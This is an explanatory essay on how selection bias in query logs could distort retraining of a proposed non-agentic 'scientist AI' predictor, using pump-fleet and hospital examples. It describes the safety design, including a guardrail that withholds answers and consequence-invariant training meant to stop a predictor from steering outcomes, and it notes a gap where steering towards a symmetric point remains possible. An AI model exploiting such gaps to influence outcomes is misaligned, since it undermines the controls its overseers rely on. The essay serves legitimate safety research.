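# Selection bias from which questions get put to a scientist AI

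## A scientist AI, its query log and the next training run

A scientist AI is a proposed AI system that models the world, answers questions with probabilities and has no goals of its own. Its users would choose its questions, and people often ask about a situation because they are about to act in it. If the developers train a new version on the stored questions and what happened afterwards, it learns from a sample shaped by users' reasons for asking. Statisticians call the resulting error selection bias. It can make a model's probabilities wrong even when every record is true and no answer affected what happened.

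Suppose a hospital doctor is about to send home a man of 71 who is recovering from pneumonia. She asks the system for the probability that he will be readmitted within 30 days, and types in his age, temperature, oxygen level and X-ray report. The system returns 0.12. She discharges him, and three weeks later he is readmitted. All of this is now in the query log, which stores questions, their context, the answers and any later outcomes. The log doesn't include her reason for asking. She discharges several such patients a week without consulting the system, but she asked about this one because he lives alone, up four flights of stairs, and had seemed muddled that morning. The log also leaves out the other men with the same readings whom she sent home without asking, most of whom stayed well.

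### The design

A group around the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio proposed the Scientist AI in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). They trace the worst dangers of advanced AI to agency, meaning the pursuit of goals by a system with the intelligence and the means to reach them, and argue that a machine can be very useful without it. The Scientist AI has two parts. A world model generates theories that would explain the data, and an inference machine answers questions by averaging over what those theories predict. Each theory's weight in the average is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood, which is how probable the theory makes the observed data. Together, these weights form the posterior. The prior halves with each extra bit needed to write the theory down, so ten extra bits make a theory 1,024 times less probable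 at the outset.

A formal version followed in July 2026 from LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal of which Bengio is co-president. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, deal with a single component, the Predictor. It takes a context $x$ and a statement $y$ and returns a number $Q(y \mid x)$, its estimate of the posterior probability

$$P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n),$$

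where $P_0$ is the prior and $D_n$ is a fixed dataset of $n$ records. The training objective is zero when $Q$ matches this posterior on every question and positive otherwise. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a specimen: the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030 goes in, and 0.05 comes out. An honest Predictor, in this vocabulary, is one that is faithful to the posterior, and Bengio and colleagues grant that the posterior can itself be mistaken if the data are thin or the prior is bad. More computing power brings $Q$ closer to $P_n$. If $P_n$ has gone wrong because the dataset is lopsided, that means closer to the wrong number.

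Before training, a process called contextualization sorts every record into one of two kinds. A factual observation is a measured value, the output of a computation that somebody actually ran, or a proven statement. Everything else is a communication act, a record that a named source said something at a particular place and time. One example in the 2026 paper is the claim in the Flat Earth Society's FAQ that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The record establishes only that the claim appears in the FAQ. Whether the claim is true is a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to infer its probability from the rest of the data. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, a non-technical overview from LawZero, imagine an internet flooded with pages that call the Earth flat. A model trained on contextualized data would learn a lot from these pages about the people who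 write them, but not necessarily anything about the Earth.

This defends against false records, but the doctor's case has none. The oxygen level is a measurement, the readmission is in the hospital's files, and her question could presumably be stored as a communication act with her name and the time. That last step is an inference, since the 2026 paper does not discuss what happens to users' questions. Storing the question this way would at least let the next model learn that somebody asked it, but not why, and it would not add the missing patients to the data.

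The safety case rests largely on a property of the training process, consequence-invariance. Informally, it is a ban on any signal that rewards, penalises, ranks or selects a Predictor because of what its answers bring about in the world. The ban excludes reinforcement learning on real-world results, and also quieter kinds of feedback, such as choosing among saved versions of the model by how well each one did after release. The formal definition uses a symmetry. Let $\sigma$ be any reshuffling of possible futures that leaves the past and all prior probabilities as they were. Write $\sigma Q$ for the Predictor that answers every question as $Q$ would answer its reshuffled version, and $T(Q \to Q')$ for the probability that one update turns $Q$ into $Q'$. Training is consequence-invariant if, for every such $\sigma$,

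$$T(Q \to Q') = T(\sigma Q \to \sigma Q').$$ If two futures are interchangeable beforehand, training may not treat a Predictor that favours one of them any differently from its mirror image. The posterior itself has the symmetry, because it depends only on the prior and on past data, and the reshuffling alters neither.

In a toy case from the same paper, a number moves up or down by one at each step, and the released forecast sets the odds of each move, within limits. A Predictor with the symmetry cannot steer the number to +5 from both sides, because any pull towards +5 comes with an equal pull towards −5 on the other side of zero. Bengio and colleagues concede that the symmetry does not prevent the Predictor from steering towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

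### How the log reaches the next dataset

Real outcomes can still reach a later model. The dataset $D_n$ stays fixed during a given training run, and whatever happens after release counts as the future. Users may ask about it, but it is not added to the data for that run. If people later observe what followed an answer, the developers may add those observations to a larger dataset $D_{n'}$, which contains $D_n$, and train a new Predictor on the whole, but only if they add them as ordinary contextualized records. Bengio and colleagues state this permission in three places, each time in about one sentence.

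The 2025 proposal by Bengio and colleagues also includes a loop, meant for research, in which the system forms competing theories, proposes experiments to distinguish them, and receives the new observations as additional data. The system favours the experiments expected to reduce its uncertainty most. Anyone can therefore look up the rule that put a particular experiment in the dataset, but there is no such rule for a question from a hospital ward.

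The problem is that "ordinary" covers two kinds of record. Weather stations take readings every day, so a rainfall reading for Montreal on 1 January 2030 will exist whether or not anybody asks about it. The man with pneumonia is in the log because his doctor asked. Once both are ordinary records, there may be nothing to tell them apart. Many of the questions LawZero has in mind are like the doctor's. Fornasiere and colleagues list, among others, whether a drug will treat a certain lung disease, whether a policy will cut carbon emissions, and whether steering left will keep a car from hitting a child. The last question comes up only in an emergency. A hospital could in principle add its complete discharge files to the training data, which would include the patients nobody asked about, but no comparable file exists for all the moments when a driver had no reason to think about steering.

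The system would also select among questions, through a guardrail around the Predictor that withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the estimated probability of a designated harm by too much. LawZero gives the example of a user who asks whether doing X, Y and Z will produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance of success, the guardrail estimates a 30% chance of harm from releasing that figure, and the user gets no number. Outcomes of refused questions would probably reach the log less often than outcomes of harmless ones, although LawZero does not discuss this.

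### Changing the outcome and choosing the question

An answer can alter the very thing it is about. Had the doctor read 0.40 on her screen instead of 0.12, she might have kept the man in for another week, and he might have recovered fully before he left. The usual name for this is performative prediction. Bengio and colleagues handle it with a consistency condition on any number $q$ that the system releases:

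$$q = Q\big(y \mid x, \mathrm{do}(\widetilde{Q}(y \mid x) = q)\big).$$

Here $\mathrm{do}(\cdot)$ means releasing that number, so the condition requires a forecast that the Predictor would still give after accounting for people's reaction to it. If several numbers satisfy the condition, or none do, the code around the Predictor has to choose by explicit criteria that people can audit. Alternatively, the 2025 proposal suggests asking for the probability assuming that the system's answer is deleted at once and influences nothing.

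If the doctor types her question and a fault really does wipe the system's answer from the screen before she reads it, she discharges the man exactly as she had planned, and the answer has no effect. The log still contains a patient who worried her and still omits the ones who did not. Remedies for performative prediction do not correct this second source of error, which comes entirely from the choice of question.

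Consequence-invariant training does not remove this selection bias either. A developer can train on $D_{n'}$ without regard to the effects of past answers and still fit a dataset whose contents depended on why people asked their questions. Bengio and colleagues require that nobody curate the data adversarially, and they think it very unlikely that data would be arranged by accident to produce a particular effect through the model's answers. But this bias can arise without any such arrangement, as it does with the doctor, who is not trying to steer the next model.

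The 2026 paper includes a probability distribution over the questions that users put to the system after release, and variables that represent which statements get observed. The distribution is used to specify that the Predictor should come close to the posterior on the kinds of questions people tend to ask. Neither element gives a developer a way to turn a query log into training data.

### The statistical vocabulary

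*Confounding* occurs when a third factor influences both of the things someone is trying to relate. For example, people who carry lighters get lung cancer more often than people who do not, because smokers carry lighters.

*Selection bias* occurs when a case's chance of entering the data depends on something related to the outcome. Suppose 100 patients on the hospital ward have identical recorded features. Twenty live alone, and 8 of them are readmitted within the month. Of the other 80, 8 are also readmitted, so the true rate is 16%. If the doctor asks about all 20 who live alone and about 10 of the others, chosen at random, the log will contain 30 patients and, on average, 9 readmissions. That is a rate of 30%, nearly twice the true rate, even though every record is correct.

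Let $x$ be the recorded features, $A$ the action (here, discharge) and $Y$ the outcome. Let $S = 1$ if somebody asked about the patient and $S = 0$ if nobody did, and let $U$ be the unrecorded reason for asking (here, living alone). The log gives an estimate of $P(Y \mid x, A, S = 1)$. Whether that is the right quantity depends on the target population, meaning the situations, and the way of acting in them, that the model is supposed to be right about. For another doctor who asks in the same circumstances and for the same reasons, 30% is the correct figure. A hospital that runs every discharge through the system overnight needs $P(Y \mid x, A)$, which is 16%.

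*Confounding by indication* is a medical term for when the reason for a treatment also predicts the patient's outcome. If a hospital sends a nurse to visit its frailest patients at home, those patients may well return to the ward more often than the unvisited ones, and a careless reader of the files would blame the nurse. A question to a scientist AI resembles a treatment in that somebody saw grounds for concern before asking it. The parallel is imperfect because the hospital's files include both visited and unvisited patients, while the log includes only the patients the doctor asked about.

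*Off-policy correction* uses data gathered under one policy, or rule for choosing, to estimate what another policy would have shown. Suppose the log did record who lived alone. The doctor asked about one in eight of the patients who lived with others, so each of those ten counts as eight. That gives $8 + 8 \times 1 = 16$ readmissions among $20 + 8 \times 10 = 100$ patients, which recovers the 16% rate. If the log doesn't record living arrangements, nobody can make this correction, because nobody can tell which of the thirty patients should count as eight.

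### What has been measured so far

The statistics are well established, but their application to a scientist AI is so far inferred. As of early October 2026, nobody appears to have published a measurement of this bias in such a system, and little of such a system exists yet. Fornasiere and colleagues say the work is under way, with much still to do, and the 2026 paper sets out requirements for contextualization but no finished algorithm. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the 2 July press release that announced the paper, describes the experiments that would test its assumptions as proposals.

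The same release excludes deliberate misuse and "one-off honest mistakes" from the safety argument. A Predictor that has learned 30% where the truth is 16% would be making an honest mistake, in the sense that it reports its posterior faithfully, but not a one-off, since it would repeat the error for every patient with those readings. The safety theorem would not account for the error, because Bengio and colleagues measure danger relative to the posterior $P_n$ and treat whether $P_n$ recognises the relevant hazards as a separate question.

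LawZero does not appear to have said how it would sample deployment records for the enlarged dataset. It might take every logged question with a known outcome, take a random share of them, or add situations nobody had asked about.

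## How the intention to act links a question to its outcome

A maintenance operator at a waterworks hears a rattle in a pump and considers overhauling it, so she asks the scientist AI how likely the pump is to fail within the year. A worn bearing causes the rattle that prompts her question, may lead her to overhaul the pump, and makes a failure more likely. The question and the outcome are therefore related before the AI answers.

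### The causal diagram

A causal diagram has one point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effect. Here the recorded features $x$ are the pump's model, age and running hours. The unrecorded reason $U$ is the worn bearing, which the operator can hear but has no field to enter. $S = 1$ if she asks, $A$ is the overhaul, and $Y$ is failure within the year. The arrows are

$$x \to \{S, A, Y\}, \qquad U \to \{S, A, Y\}, \qquad S \leftrightarrow A, \qquad A \to Y.$$

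The two-headed arrow between $S$ and $A$ stands for the intention to act, which precedes and causes both. No arrow runs from $S$ to $Y$, because typing a question does not affect the pump. If the operator read the answer and changed her plans, the diagram would also need an arrow from $S$ to $A$. The pump examples below don't need that arrow, because every answer stays sealed in an envelope until the year is over.

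The log contains only cases with $S = 1$, and looking only at those cases can create associations that do not exist in the fleet as a whole. *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias* (Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins, 2004) lists three reasons, apart from chance, why two variables can be associated. One may cause the other, they may share a cause, or the analyst may be looking only at cases where a common effect of the two is present. In the paper's example of a common effect, a genetic variant and smoking both cause heart disease, and smokers in the general population are no more likely than anyone else to have the variant. Among heart patients, however, people without the variant are more likely to smoke than those with it, since something else probably caused their disease.

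In the formal model behind the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues treat the variables that pick out each observation as causally exogenous, meaning that nothing else in the model causes them. That assumption may be reasonable for a rain gauge, but for a log of users' questions it would remove the arrows into $S$, which are the source of the selection bias.

### Four routes from a question to an outcome

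The most direct route runs through the unrecorded reason, which is a worn bearing here and was living alone in the doctor's log. In symbols,

$$P(Y \mid x, S = 1) = \sum_u P(Y \mid x, u, S = 1)\, P(u \mid x, S = 1).$$

The last factor is the mix of good and bad bearings among the pumps people asked about, which differs from the mix in the whole fleet. Hernán and colleagues reserve "selection bias" for errors that involve a common effect. In *A potential outcomes approach to selection bias*, Kenah (2020) argues that this definition is too narrow, because a factor that influences both entry into a study and the disease can distort a risk ratio even when entry is unrelated to the exposure.

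Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a related problem in the usage logs of language models. Users choose which model to use, and the factors behind that choice can also affect how they judge the output. A raw comparison of logged scores therefore reflects differences between users as well as between models. In Jin and Syrgkanis's analysis, a small randomised experiment and a simulator are enough to make the comparison valid, and the large log only reduces estimation error.

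People who ask also act differently from people who do not. Suppose the operators picked 1,250 pumps by lottery, asked about those, overhauled all of them and left the rest of the fleet alone. The logged pumps' bearings would have been no worse than average before the overhauls, yet those pumps would fail less often than the others. If the log did not record the overhauls, a model retrained on it would underestimate the risk of leaving a pump alone. The sealed answers did not cause this bias, because the operators had decided on the overhauls before they asked.

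An action is also evidence about the situation that led to it. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) documents a version of this in language models used to simulate people in experiments. Changing the action described in the prompt also changes the kind of person the model infers, so the simulated groups differ before the action has had any effect. The paper tested negative control outcomes, which the action should not be able to change, and found that they differed substantially between the two groups across models and datasets before any adjustment. It attributes the difference to the models' skill at abductive reasoning, or inferring a likely cause from what they observe. A good Predictor would presumably infer a rattle from an overhaul in the same way.

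Some questions in the log have no recorded outcome, and people report some results more readily than others. *Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) gives the example of a training programme whose better-paid graduates report their earnings more often than the rest. Reporting can also depend on a cause of the outcome. In a follow-up study that Hernán and colleagues describe, the sickest HIV patients drop out because they are too ill to attend.

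Suppose that 20 of 100 pumps fail, and that operators report every failure but only half of the pumps that kept running. The log then contains 20 failures and 40 survivals, a failure rate of 33% instead of 20%. This bias would occur even if operators asked about every pump. Halving the survivals doubles the odds of failure among overhauled pumps and among the others, so the ratio of the two odds is unchanged. Bareinboim and colleagues note that this odds ratio is recoverable when only the outcome determines which cases enter the data, although $P(Y \mid x)$ is not.

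Selection can also link two unrelated reasons for asking a question. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, Berkson (1946) pointed out that two diseases with no connection in the population can be associated among hospital patients if each makes admission more likely. *Observations by a statistical watchdog* recounts a later case, in which a professor had concluded from autopsy data that arteriosclerosis and cancer were negatively correlated. Two critics showed with a numerical example that different death risks could produce this pattern even if the diseases were unrelated among the living. Statisticians call this error Berkson's bias.

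Suppose a company asks the AI about a project only if the project is costly or risky. Of its 1,000 projects, 200 are costly, 200 are risky, and 40 are both, so cost and risk are unrelated. The company records the cost, but the risk is a hunch that nobody writes down. Risky projects fail half the time and the others 10% of the time, so cheap and costly projects both have an 18% failure rate. The log contains all 200 costly projects, and 18% of them fail. It also contains 160 cheap projects, but the company asked about these only because they were risky, so half of them fail. A model retrained on this log would learn that spending more money prevents failure.

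Something similar should happen whenever a recorded feature is a reason to ask. If a doctor asks about every patient with a bad X-ray, but about others only when something else worries her, the log will contain few patients with clean X-rays, and those few will have something else wrong with them. A model trained on her questions would then underestimate how reassuring a clean X-ray is.

### The pump log in numbers

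The next example combines an unrecorded reason with a difference in how people act. The inputs are invented, and the other numbers are calculated from them.

A fleet has 10,000 pumps with identical records. Of these, 1,000 make a noise that nobody logs. Without an overhaul, 40% of noisy pumps and 2% of quiet pumps fail within the year, and an overhaul halves either risk. Operators ask about roughly 80% of the noisy pumps and 5% of the quiet ones. Of the pumps they ask about, they overhaul 75% of the noisy ones and 10% of the quiet ones. They never overhaul a pump without asking first. The answers stay sealed, and every outcome is reported.

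| Group | Pumps | Risk of failure | Expected failures |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Asked about, noisy, overhauled | 600 | 20% | 120 |
| Asked about, noisy, not overhauled | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Asked about, quiet, overhauled | 45 | 1% | 0.45 |
| Asked about, quiet, not overhauled | 405 | 2% | 8.1 |
| Not asked about, noisy | 200 | 40% | 80 |
| Not asked about, quiet | 8,550 | 2% | 171 |
| Whole fleet | 10,000 | 4.6% | 459.55 |

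If nobody overhauled any pumps, 400 noisy and 180 quiet ones would fail, or 5.8% of the fleet. Overhauls reduce this to 4.6%. But the log contains only the 1,250 pumps that somebody asked about, and 208.55 of these, or 16.7%, are expected to fail. Noisy pumps make up 64% of the log but only 10% of the fleet. Without overhauls, the failure rate in the log would have been $(320 + 9)/1{,}250 = 26.3\%$, so the extra maintenance hides part of the difference between the logged pumps and the rest.

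The log is even more misleading about the effect of overhauls. An overhaul halves every pump's risk of failure, but the overall failure rates in the log make it look as if an overhaul raises the risk by more than a quarter. The expected number of failures is 120.45 among the 645 overhauled pumps (18.7%) and 88.1 among the 605 logged pumps that the operators left alone (14.6%). The overhauled pumps have the higher rate because 93% of them were noisy, compared with 33% of the others. If the log recorded the noise, an analyst could analyze noisy and quiet pumps separately and would find failure rates of 20% with an overhaul and 40% without for noisy pumps, and 1% and 2% for quiet ones.

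Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* gives the example of a medicine whose higher doses are associated with better recovery in the whole population but worse recovery within each sex.

Adding the 8,750 pumps nobody asked about makes the company's comparison worse. The group without overhauls grows to 9,355 pumps with 339.1 expected failures, a rate of 3.6%, and an overhaul now appears to multiply the risk by five. The complete records give the right failure rate for the fleet because no selection is left. But operators still overhaul mainly the pumps that sound bad, which is confounding by indication. Some of this confounding was hidden in the log because it left out thousands of quiet pumps that nobody thought of overhauling. A developer who corrects one of the two errors therefore cannot assume that the other will shrink.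 Bareinboim and Tian note in *Recovering Causal Effects from Selection Bias* that when selection and confounding occur together, combining the known methods for each does not always work directly.

### When the log makes a hazard look mild

The people asking so far have had grounds for worry, but when people ask because they are careful, the error can go the other way. Suppose another fleet has 10,000 pumps with identical records and no overhauls. Careful crews run 2,000 of the pumps and grease the bearings on time, though nobody logs the greasing. Of their pumps, 1% fail, compared with 7% of the other 8,000. The fleet has 580 failures in total, or 5.8%, the same as in the noisy fleet without overhauls.

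Suppose the careful crews ask about half of their pumps, and the other crews ask about one in twenty of theirs. The log then contains 1,000 well-kept pumps with 10 failures and 400 ordinary pumps with 28. The failure rate in the log is 2.7%, less than half the true rate.

Epidemiologists know this pattern from studies of volunteers and workers. Hernán and colleagues describe a study of a factory chemical that includes only workers who are still on the job when the researchers count the outcomes. Workers' underlying health affects both whether they are still at work and whether they die, and the chemical itself may have given some workers disabling asthma that forced them out. Studying only those who remain can make the chemical look safer than it is.

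A real fleet could have both rattling pumps and careful crews. The two errors would partly offset each other and might even cancel. Since the log records neither the noise nor the greasing, an analyst with only the log could not tell whether its failure rate was too high or too low.

### When selection does no harm

Selection leaves $P(Y \mid x)$ intact if

$$Y \perp S \mid x,$$

which means that once the recorded features are known, learning whether somebody asked gives no further information about the outcome. In that case $P(Y \mid x, S = 1)$ equals $P(Y \mid x)$. If some outcomes go unreported, $S$ has to stand for entry into the training data, so that the condition covers the reporting as well as the asking.

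A log can satisfy this condition and still be very unrepresentative. Suppose operators ask about every pump over fifteen years old and no others, and handle these pumps as they would have without asking. The log then contains only old pumps, but its failure rate for each age and model it covers is correct. It provides no evidence about younger pumps. The condition can also hold for some values of $x$ and fail for others. In the company's log, the rate for costly projects is correct because the company asks about all of them, and only the rate for cheap projects is wrong.

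Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, given a causal diagram with a node $S$ for entry into the data, $P(Y \mid x)$ is recoverable from the selected data alone if and only if the diagram makes $S$ and $Y$ independent given $x$. Sufficiency is easy to show. To prove necessity, they construct, for any diagram without this independence, two worlds that produce the same selected data but have different values of $P(Y \mid x)$.

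A pump log with the same 1,250 pumps, the same overhauls and the same failure rates could also come from a second fleet, in which operators ask about one pump in eight at random, 16.7% of all pumps fail, and overhauls do slight damage. Ten times as many records would not help the analyst tell which fleet they came from. The analyst has to know something about how the questions arose, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn that the data themselves can rarely reveal a selection bias.

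Outside information can make up for some of what is missing. Suppose the log also records a further variable $c$, and that $Y$ and $S$ are independent given $x$ and $c$. If somebody knows from another source how common each value of $c$ is, Bareinboim and colleagues show that

$$P(Y \mid x) = \sum_c P(Y \mid x, c, S = 1)\, P(c \mid x).$$

Suppose the operators start logging the noise, and an inspection shows that 10% of the fleet is noisy. In the log, 25% of the noisy pumps and 1.9% of the quiet ones fail, so the formula gives $0.1 \times 25\% + 0.9 \times 1.9\% = 4.2\%$. This is much closer to the truth than 16.7%, but it matches neither the 4.6% of pumps that fail in practice nor the 5.8% that would fail without overhauls.

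The formula gives the wrong rate because $Y$ and $S$ are not independent given noise alone. Three quarters of the noisy pumps in the log had an overhaul, and none of the noisy pumps outside it did. The 4.2% is the failure rate the fleet would have if operators asked about every pump and then treated it as they now treat the ones they ask about. To get the rate without overhauls, the analyst has to use only the logged pumps that operators did not overhaul, which gives $0.1 \times 40\% + 0.9 \times 2\% = 5.8\%$. Reweighting the records by the chance of being asked relies on the same kind of independence.

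Kenah makes a related distinction between describing a population and estimating an effect. A description is valid if entry into the study is independent of the disease, given the exposure and the measured covariates. To estimate an effect, adjusting for the covariates must also remove confounding. The complete pump records meet the first requirement but not the second, so they give the fleet's correct failure rate but make overhauls look harmful.

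### Forecasting for askers and describing the world

The 16.7% figure is the right forecast for the next pump somebody asks about, provided that operators keep asking for the same reasons and treating pumps the same way, even though it is badly wrong for the fleet as a whole. Under those conditions, the next question comes from the same process as those in the log. The pump has a 64% chance of being noisy, with a 25% risk under the usual handling, and a 36% chance of being quiet, with a 1.9% risk, so its overall risk is $0.64 \times 25\% + 0.36 \times 1.9\% = 16.7\%$.

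A Predictor that answered 4.6% would not account for the operator having seen a reason to ask. Over 1,250 such questions, it would predict 57 failures, but about 209 would occur. The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. If the waterworks ran every pump through the system overnight and the Predictor returned 16.7% each time, it would predict 1,668 failures in a fleet that has about 460.

Both numbers can come from the same posterior, because they are conditioned on different contexts. The answer should be 16.7% if the context includes the fact that an operator asked about this pump for her own reasons, and 4.6% if it contains only the pump's records. A scientist AI could in principle distinguish the two cases, since its contexts can include statements about who said what. But a log in which $S$ is always 1 provides evidence only for the 16.7% figure.

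Bengio and colleagues aim for a Predictor whose answers are close to the posterior on the questions people tend to ask. This target suits a service for the people asking. They warn that, with finite training, a Predictor may still be overconfident on rarely asked questions.

The operator may also want to know whether to overhaul the pump. For that she needs the risk of failure with and without an overhaul for the same pumps. Among the pumps that operators ask about, the risk is 13.2% with an overhaul and 26.3% without one. The log's figures, 18.7% for overhauled pumps and 14.6% for pumps left alone, are sound forecasts when operators make that choice for their usual reasons, but using them as advice would wrongly lead her to expect that an overhaul raises the risk. If a manager stopped all overhauls because of these figures, the expected number of failures in the fleet would rise from about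 460 to 580 a year. The forecast for pumps that operators ask about would also become inaccurate, because 26.3% of them would break down instead of 16.7%.

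## Measured cases in which being asked about predicted the outcome

The pump example was made up, but hospitals keep real records of a similar kind. A doctor who orders a blood test is asking a question about a patient, usually because something prompted her to. Hospital records also include patients for whom nobody ordered the test, whereas an AI's query log would omit the cases nobody asked about. Researchers can therefore compare the two groups and measure how well the order alone, without the test result, predicts what happened to the patient.

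### Laboratory tests

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, made this comparison for 669,452 patients treated at two large Boston hospitals between July 2005 and July 2006. For each of 272 common laboratory tests, they fitted a model to predict whether a patient was still alive, according to the hospitals' records, three years after that period ended. In the first experiment, the model's only inputs were the patient's age, sex and race, and whether anyone had ordered the test.

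Ordering the test was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests (86%), even after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die than similar patients who had not, and blood gas tests had some of the highest odds ratios. For the other 22, patients who had the test were more likely to survive. These included cholesterol tests and the prostate test PSA, which the two hospitals typically ordered at routine check-ups. The same set of files therefore contains both errors from the pump fleets, with blood gas tests resembling questions about a rattling pump and cholesterol tests resembling questions from a careful crew.

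The 86% is a share of tests and doesn't measure how large the bias is, because with this many patients even a weak association can be statistically significant. The white blood cell count shows the scale better. Doctors ordered it for 34% of the patients, and 92.9% of those survived, compared with 95.0% of all patients. This implies that about 96.1% of the untested patients survived, so the odds of death were roughly 1.9 times as high for tested patients as for untested ones. Age explains some of this difference, since the tested patients were about four years older than the average patient. Agniel and colleagues estimated an odds ratio of 1.45 after adjusting for age, sex and race.

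If these white-cell orders were an AI's query log, the death rate in the log would be 7.1%, against 5.0% for the hospitals as a whole. A model that applied the log's rate to every patient would predict about 47,500 deaths instead of 33,500. Recording age, sex and race in the log would reduce the error but not remove it. Suppose that, among patients of the same age, sex and race, 4% of those without a white-cell count die. With an odds ratio of 1.45, 5.7% of those with a count die. If a third of the group has a count, the death rate in the whole group is 4.6%, so the log's 5.7% is about a quarter too high.

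The second experiment compared the result of a test with its timing. For white-cell counts, the timing could matter more than whether the result was normal:

| When the count took place | Result | Alive three years later |
|---|---|---:|
| At 4 am | Normal | 85.4% |
| At 4 pm | Abnormally low | 93.0% |
| At 4 pm | Abnormally high | 91.4% |
| Less than a day after the last count | Normal | 78.9% |
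| At least a year after the last count | Abnormally low | 97.4% |
| At least a year after the last count | Abnormally high | 95.3% |

A patient with a normal result at 4 am was more likely to die than one with an abnormal result at 4 pm. The timing of a test is informative because doctors generally see only sick patients in the middle of the night and seldom repeat the test within a day unless they are worried. Night tests are also more common among patients staying in the hospital, but controlling for the clinical setting explained only part of the association between timing and survival. For 174 tests, the timing or the result improved on predictions of survival from age, sex and race, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them.

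Agniel and colleagues repeated the analysis with readmission within 30 days as the outcome, which is what the doctor in the pneumonia example wanted to know. When they used pairs of consecutive tests, timing predicted readmission better for 56 of 70 tests.

They argue that analysts should not treat these patterns as noise. The timing of a 4 am order reflects some of the doctor's experience and her impression of the patient, which she usually doesn't record anywhere else. If a query log stored the time of each question, a Predictor could similarly learn that night-time questions tend to concern patients in trouble, and so recover part of the unrecorded reason for asking. This would work only while night-time questions came from worried doctors. If the hospital scheduled its overnight run of all discharges for 4 am, the timestamp would carry no information about the patient, and a model trained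 on the old log would flag every patient in the run. Agniel and colleagues similarly think their own models might be useful only at the two hospitals where they did the study.

Test orders seem to be the closest thing to logged questions that anyone has measured on this scale, but they differ in several ways. A test result can change a patient's treatment, so the association with survival reflects both the doctor's reasons for ordering the test and what she did afterwards. If the treatment helped, those reasons indicated a greater risk than the odds ratio of 1.45 suggests. The models were also deliberately crude, leaving out diagnoses, drugs and smoking, all of which a hospital could record and a doctor might well include in her question. If the log contained that information, the remaining bias could be much smaller. For some tests, the hour may also matter biologically, because the level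 of the substance in the blood changes over the day.

The bias can get worse when an analyst keeps only the more complete records. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) compared the amount of data on 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care with a standard rating of their physical health, on which class 1 is the healthiest. Patients in class 4 had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as those in class 1, and medication orders on 6.85 times as many. Selecting patients with plenty of results therefore produces a sicker sample. A developer who dropped cases with little context or no follow-up from a query log could expect something similar, at least for questions about health.

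### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s a group at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon wanted to find out which pneumonia patients doctors could safely treat at home. It had the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom had died there. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (1997), Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues used 9,847 of these cases to build eight kinds of model, including a neural network, logistic regression and a system that learned if-then rules. They tested them on the remaining 4,352.

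In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe a rule-learning system meant to help doctors decide which patients to send home. They point out that every patient in the records had been admitted to hospital. Because the model had learned only who was likely to die in hospital, they renamed its two answers from "outpatient" and "admit" to "low risk" and "high risk". The doctors on the project wanted no more than about 1% of the patients it called low-risk to die. One version met this target by calling 1,521 of the test patients low-risk, of whom 15 died. But all 1,521 had hospital care. To use the model to send patients home, a doctor has to assume that these patients would have done no worse there, and the records include nobody treated at home to confirm it. Ambrosino and colleagues planned to check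 this against a second study that covered both inpatients and outpatients.

The assumption failed for people with asthma. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule-learning system produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Logistic regression showed the same pattern, as did a newer kind of model that Caruana and colleagues trained on the same patients two decades later. Doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia. According to the paper, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than the rest.

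An unlogged overhaul causes the same kind of error. The data given to the models included asthma but not the extra care that came with it, so the models attributed the benefit of that care to the asthma. A doctor who followed the rule would have sent home patients whose low death rate depended on being in hospital.

The explanation is plausible, but nobody appears to have tested it on these data. Caruana and colleagues give no figures for how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care or what it did for them. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk to the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), reports that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors judged that it was probably a true pattern and that fast admission was the probable reason. Caruana (2017), a set of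 lecture slides, adds that people with asthma also tend to seek care sooner. The way hospitals chose their inpatients could also have contributed. If they admitted asthmatic patients with mild pneumonia but sent home others who were equally ill, the asthmatic patients in the records would have had milder pneumonia on average, and would have died less often even with identical care. These explanations could all be true at once. Recording the treatment would fix most of the problem if treatment explains the lower death rate, but none of it if admission decisions do, because the missing data are about patients who went home.

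Testing on held-out cases could not have exposed the error, because the 4,352 test patients came from the same hospitals and had the same kind of care, so the rule about asthma was correct for them too. The choice of method did not help much either. Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight models were within one percentage point of one another over the range that mattered for sending patients home. The team noticed the asthma rule because a person could read it. They then declined to use the more accurate neural network on patients because nobody could tell what else it had learned.

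The later model is also readable, and it revealed more patterns of this kind. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. Experts can repair such a model by deleting a term or redrawing its curve. They can do this for asthma because it is in the records. The doctor never recorded in the log whether patients lived alone, so a model trained on that log would have no term for an expert to delete and would spread the excess risk over all patients with the same readings.

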